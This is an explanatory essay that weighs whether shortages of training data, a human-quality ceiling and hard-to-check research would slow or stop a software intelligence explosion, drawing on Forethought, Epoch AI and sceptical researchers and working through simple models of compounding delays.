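So far the shortage of text has not stopped progress. AI's most famous mathematical results came in 2026, by which time good text should have run out according to the first forecast. AI might have improved faster with more text, but a company that runs out of one kind of data can evidently switch to another. The harder case is when people have no better data of any kind to offer.

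### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world, examines that case in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A software intelligence explosion would begin when AI systems took over AI research and built better AI researchers, which would then build better ones still. The number of computer chips would stay roughly fixed, so all the improvement would have to come from better methods and data.

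The essay distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage in training data. Suppose a company wants to train an AI to build financial models and has 1,000 finished spreadsheets. If it needs 10,000, it has a shortage of quantity. If mediocre analysts made the spreadsheets, it has a shortage of quality. If none of the spreadsheets shows the steps taken to build it, the company has a shortage of coverage, which more finished spreadsheets would not fix.

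Forethought is least worried about the quantity of data. Better software, by definition, needs less computing and less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Quality is harder because of what the essay calls the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the level of the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Below the ceiling, a company can get better data by hiring better people. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. AI has to make the data above the ceiling because there is nobody better to hire.

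One way for a model to keep improving is to think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero did this by training its network to choose the moves that its search had found. But the extra thinking takes computing power, which would be scarce in an intelligence explosion without new chips.

The human ceiling does not stop improvement, because people can often set and mark problems they can't solve. Forethought also points out that training data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, crossing the ceiling may not matter much.

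The coverage problem is less obvious. A language model understands how language models work largely because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. Models also need far more text than people do to learn the same thing. If an AI invented a new design, there might be only one paper about it. A good human researcher could read the paper and start using the idea, but an AI that learns this inefficiently might not understand its own invention very well. It could fall behind people on the techniques it created, even if it matched them on the ones it inherited. Forethought calls this handicap the paradigm tax.

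An AI could make up for the missing articles and programs by writing them itself, or by finding a way to learn from fewer examples. Either would take time and computing. Its disadvantage with new techniques should also shrink, and may even reverse, once AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Thousands of copies of an AI could simultaneously practise a technique invented last month, when no person has years of experience with it.

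The Riemann proof gives some reason to think that AI can manage the added difficulty of working on ideas humans haven't explained. Claude could work with the proof's long chain of theta lifts even though nobody had written tutorials on it. But this was a fairly mild version of the problem, because Claude had the help of a large literature on ordinary theta lifts, a proof checker and a human expert.

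Forethought concludes that both handicaps would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Steps that get shorter

A process can be slower at every stage and still speed up. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a handicap, the two stages might take six months and one and a half months, but the second would still take only a quarter as long as the first.

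A longer series shows what this does to the total. Suppose AI improves in steps of equal size, the first takes 12 months, and each one after that takes two-thirds as long as the one before. All the steps together take

12 + 8 + 5.3 + 3.6 + … = 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

If every step takes 50% longer, the steps take 18 + 12 + 8 + 5.3 + … months, or 54 months in total. Each step is still two-thirds as long as the last, so the acceleration is unchanged. If after the second step AI learned to master new ideas quickly and no longer needed the extra time, only the first two steps would be longer and the total would be 46 months.

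No real process could go through infinitely many steps. The tenth step would take less than ten days, but large training runs now take months. If no step could take less than a month, the steps would get shorter for about 34 months and then continue at one a month. Progress would then be very fast but no longer speeding up.

The result is different if the handicap grows. In the last three rows of this table, the first step takes 1.5 times as long as it would have, and the handicap is then multiplied by a fixed factor at each step:

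| Handicap | First four steps, in months | All steps together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 36 months |
| 1.5 at every step | 18, 12, 8, 5.3 | 54 months |
| Starts at 1.5, grows by a factor of 1.2 | 18, 14.4, 11.5, 9.2 | 90 months |
| Starts at 1.5, grows by a factor of 1.5 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | No limit |
| Starts at 1.5, grows by a factor of 1.8 | 18, 21.6, 25.9, 31.1 | No limit |

Progress speeds up only if the growth factor multiplied by two-thirds is less than one. At a factor of 1.5 the pace is constant, and above that it slows. Only a handicap that compounds can stop the acceleration. One that rises by a fixed amount each time, from 1.5 to 2 to 2.5 and so on, also stretches the total to 90 months but doesn't stop the acceleration.

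Forethought expects the handicap to stay the same because no step after AI passes the ceiling can use better human data, so each step loses the same help. This is a good argument about what AI loses, but it doesn't show how hard that help is to replace. That depends largely on how hard it is to tell good work from bad as the work gets more advanced.

In some fields, checking results hardly gets harder as the results improve. AlphaGo Zero's last game was as easy to score as its first, and a proof checker doesn't need to be cleverer to check a cleverer proof. In other fields, checking gets much harder. First Proof needed about 30 mathematicians to referee the answers to ten small problems, and specialists are still trying to understand the Riemann proof. The evidence therefore suggests that the handicap stays constant where software can do the checking and grows where people have to do it.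 Nobody has measured whether it would grow fast enough to cancel the acceleration.

AI research is somewhere in between. Training a model with a new method shows whether the method works, but some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so a reliable test may need a large and expensive training run.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even without a handicap, anyone who expects progress to speed up has to explain why each step would be shorter than the last. In most fields, each step seems to take more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers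 as in the early 1970s. They calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't follow that AI progress would slow. Chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before (1.15²⁰ ≈ 16). If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and doubling the density had doubled their number, there would have been twice as many researchers for each new doubling, which needed only about 15% more. Each doubling would then have taken about 58% as long as the last (1.15/2).

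The figures for the whole economy suggest the opposite. At 2% growth a year, income per person doubles every 35 years. Research effort would have to grow more than sixfold in that time to sustain that growth, so doubling the number of researchers each time income doubles would not be nearly enough.

Forecasters combine these two effects in a number called the returns to software research, r. If researchers double all the work they have ever done on AI software, its efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose that doubling the efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI can do each month, because twice as many copies can run on the same chips. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last and gets it done at twice the speed, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

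2^(1/r) / 2

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and the pace is constant. When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The factor of two-thirds in the worked example corresponds to an r of about 2.4.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and their assumptions probably bias them in both directions. Many assume that software gets three times as efficient each year. The post's guess is ten times, with a range from two to 50, which would make r much larger. But the estimates also assume that all the improvement comes from research, when some comes from using bigger computers. Correcting for that would make r smaller.

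One experiment compared the design behind today's language models with an older one. The newer design needed 6.3 times less computing to reach the same level in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. The advantage grew with the size of the runs, without any new idea, so an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips might not produce gains of this kind.

Forethought accepts that software might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing, and that this would halve r. In the worked example, each step would then take eight-ninths as long as the last instead of two-thirds. If the first step still took 12 months, the total would rise from 36 months to 108, a much longer delay than if every step took 50% longer. If r had started at 1.8, halving it would bring it below 1, and progress would slow down.

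The essay treats this as a shortage of computing power, not of data, and says it could very plausibly block an explosion. That classification is reasonable, but it makes the title's claim narrower than it first appears. Epoch AI's author also now considers an explosion less likely, but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency in one year.

Better data could change this calculation again. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better training data, and improving data may not require ever larger training runs. But if Epoch is right, the human-quality ceiling matters more than most forecasts assume, because past progress came partly from collecting human expertise, and the supply left to collect will eventually run out.

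### Skills that nobody has written down

Some doubt that AI would take over AI research so soon. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, the researcher Tom Reed argues that the data this would require doesn't exist yet. AI research involves choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computer clusters and making the chips for them. People learn these skills on the job and write down little of what they learn, and even an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need data to learn from.

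Companies could collect the data. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining what they were doing. He thinks recording enough to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and people would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. These delays could add several years.

People who supply training data see a similar problem now. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for leading AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist hidden instructions from attackers, and only a few experts are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks. McIntyre warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

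Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best precedent. AlphaZero mastered chess with four hours of training, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that self-driving cars, despite a similar approach, took decades because safety and practical limits slowed every round of learning. Work that depends on physical trials would be slowed in the same way.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more optimistic because he separates a trained network from the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both. Similarly, the human brain wasn't selected for its ability to do algebra, but it can learn algebra. An AI that found a much better learning method on a computer could then use it to learn ordinary jobs from modest amounts of data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the AI would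 have more than 300 years of experience of each job.

But all of that experience would come in four-month stretches. It would include many examples of starting a project but very few of finding out, five years later, that starting it was a mistake. This matters most for skills such as running a company or choosing a line of research, which are the ones Reed worries about.

A reader of the essay raised a related objection, that research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, has to keep up with a changing field. That may require learning from very few examples, so AI might have to learn as efficiently as people before an explosion could start. Forethought expects AI to make up for this weakness with speed, numbers and constant testing, though it admits that the weak areas would slow progress a lot. Neither side has measured this directly, and most of the disagreement reported in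 Transformer is about whether the change would take months or many years.

### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can improve itself use checkable tasks, so they may overestimate this ability. When the researchers' project had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

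A gap of this kind could limit the pace of the whole process. Suppose half the work in AI research is easy to check, and AI learns to do that half 100 times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, the research as a whole goes only about twice as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

If 90% of the work were easy to check, the research would go about nine times as fast. So the speed of AI research could depend less on how good AI gets at mathematics and programming than on how much of the work is as easy to check as they are.

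That share can change. A researcher with good taste might run one carefully chosen experiment, while an AI runs 100 and keeps the best, replacing judgement with measurement. This works only while there is enough computing power to run them all. AI is also improving quickly at work that people have to judge, as its scores on the Remote Labor Index show. The gap could still be growing if AI is improving even faster at checkable tasks, but rates of progress on such different tests are hard to compare.

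The rejected papers are early evidence, and human researchers often have papers rejected too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, it will be much harder to argue that open-ended work must hold the rest back.
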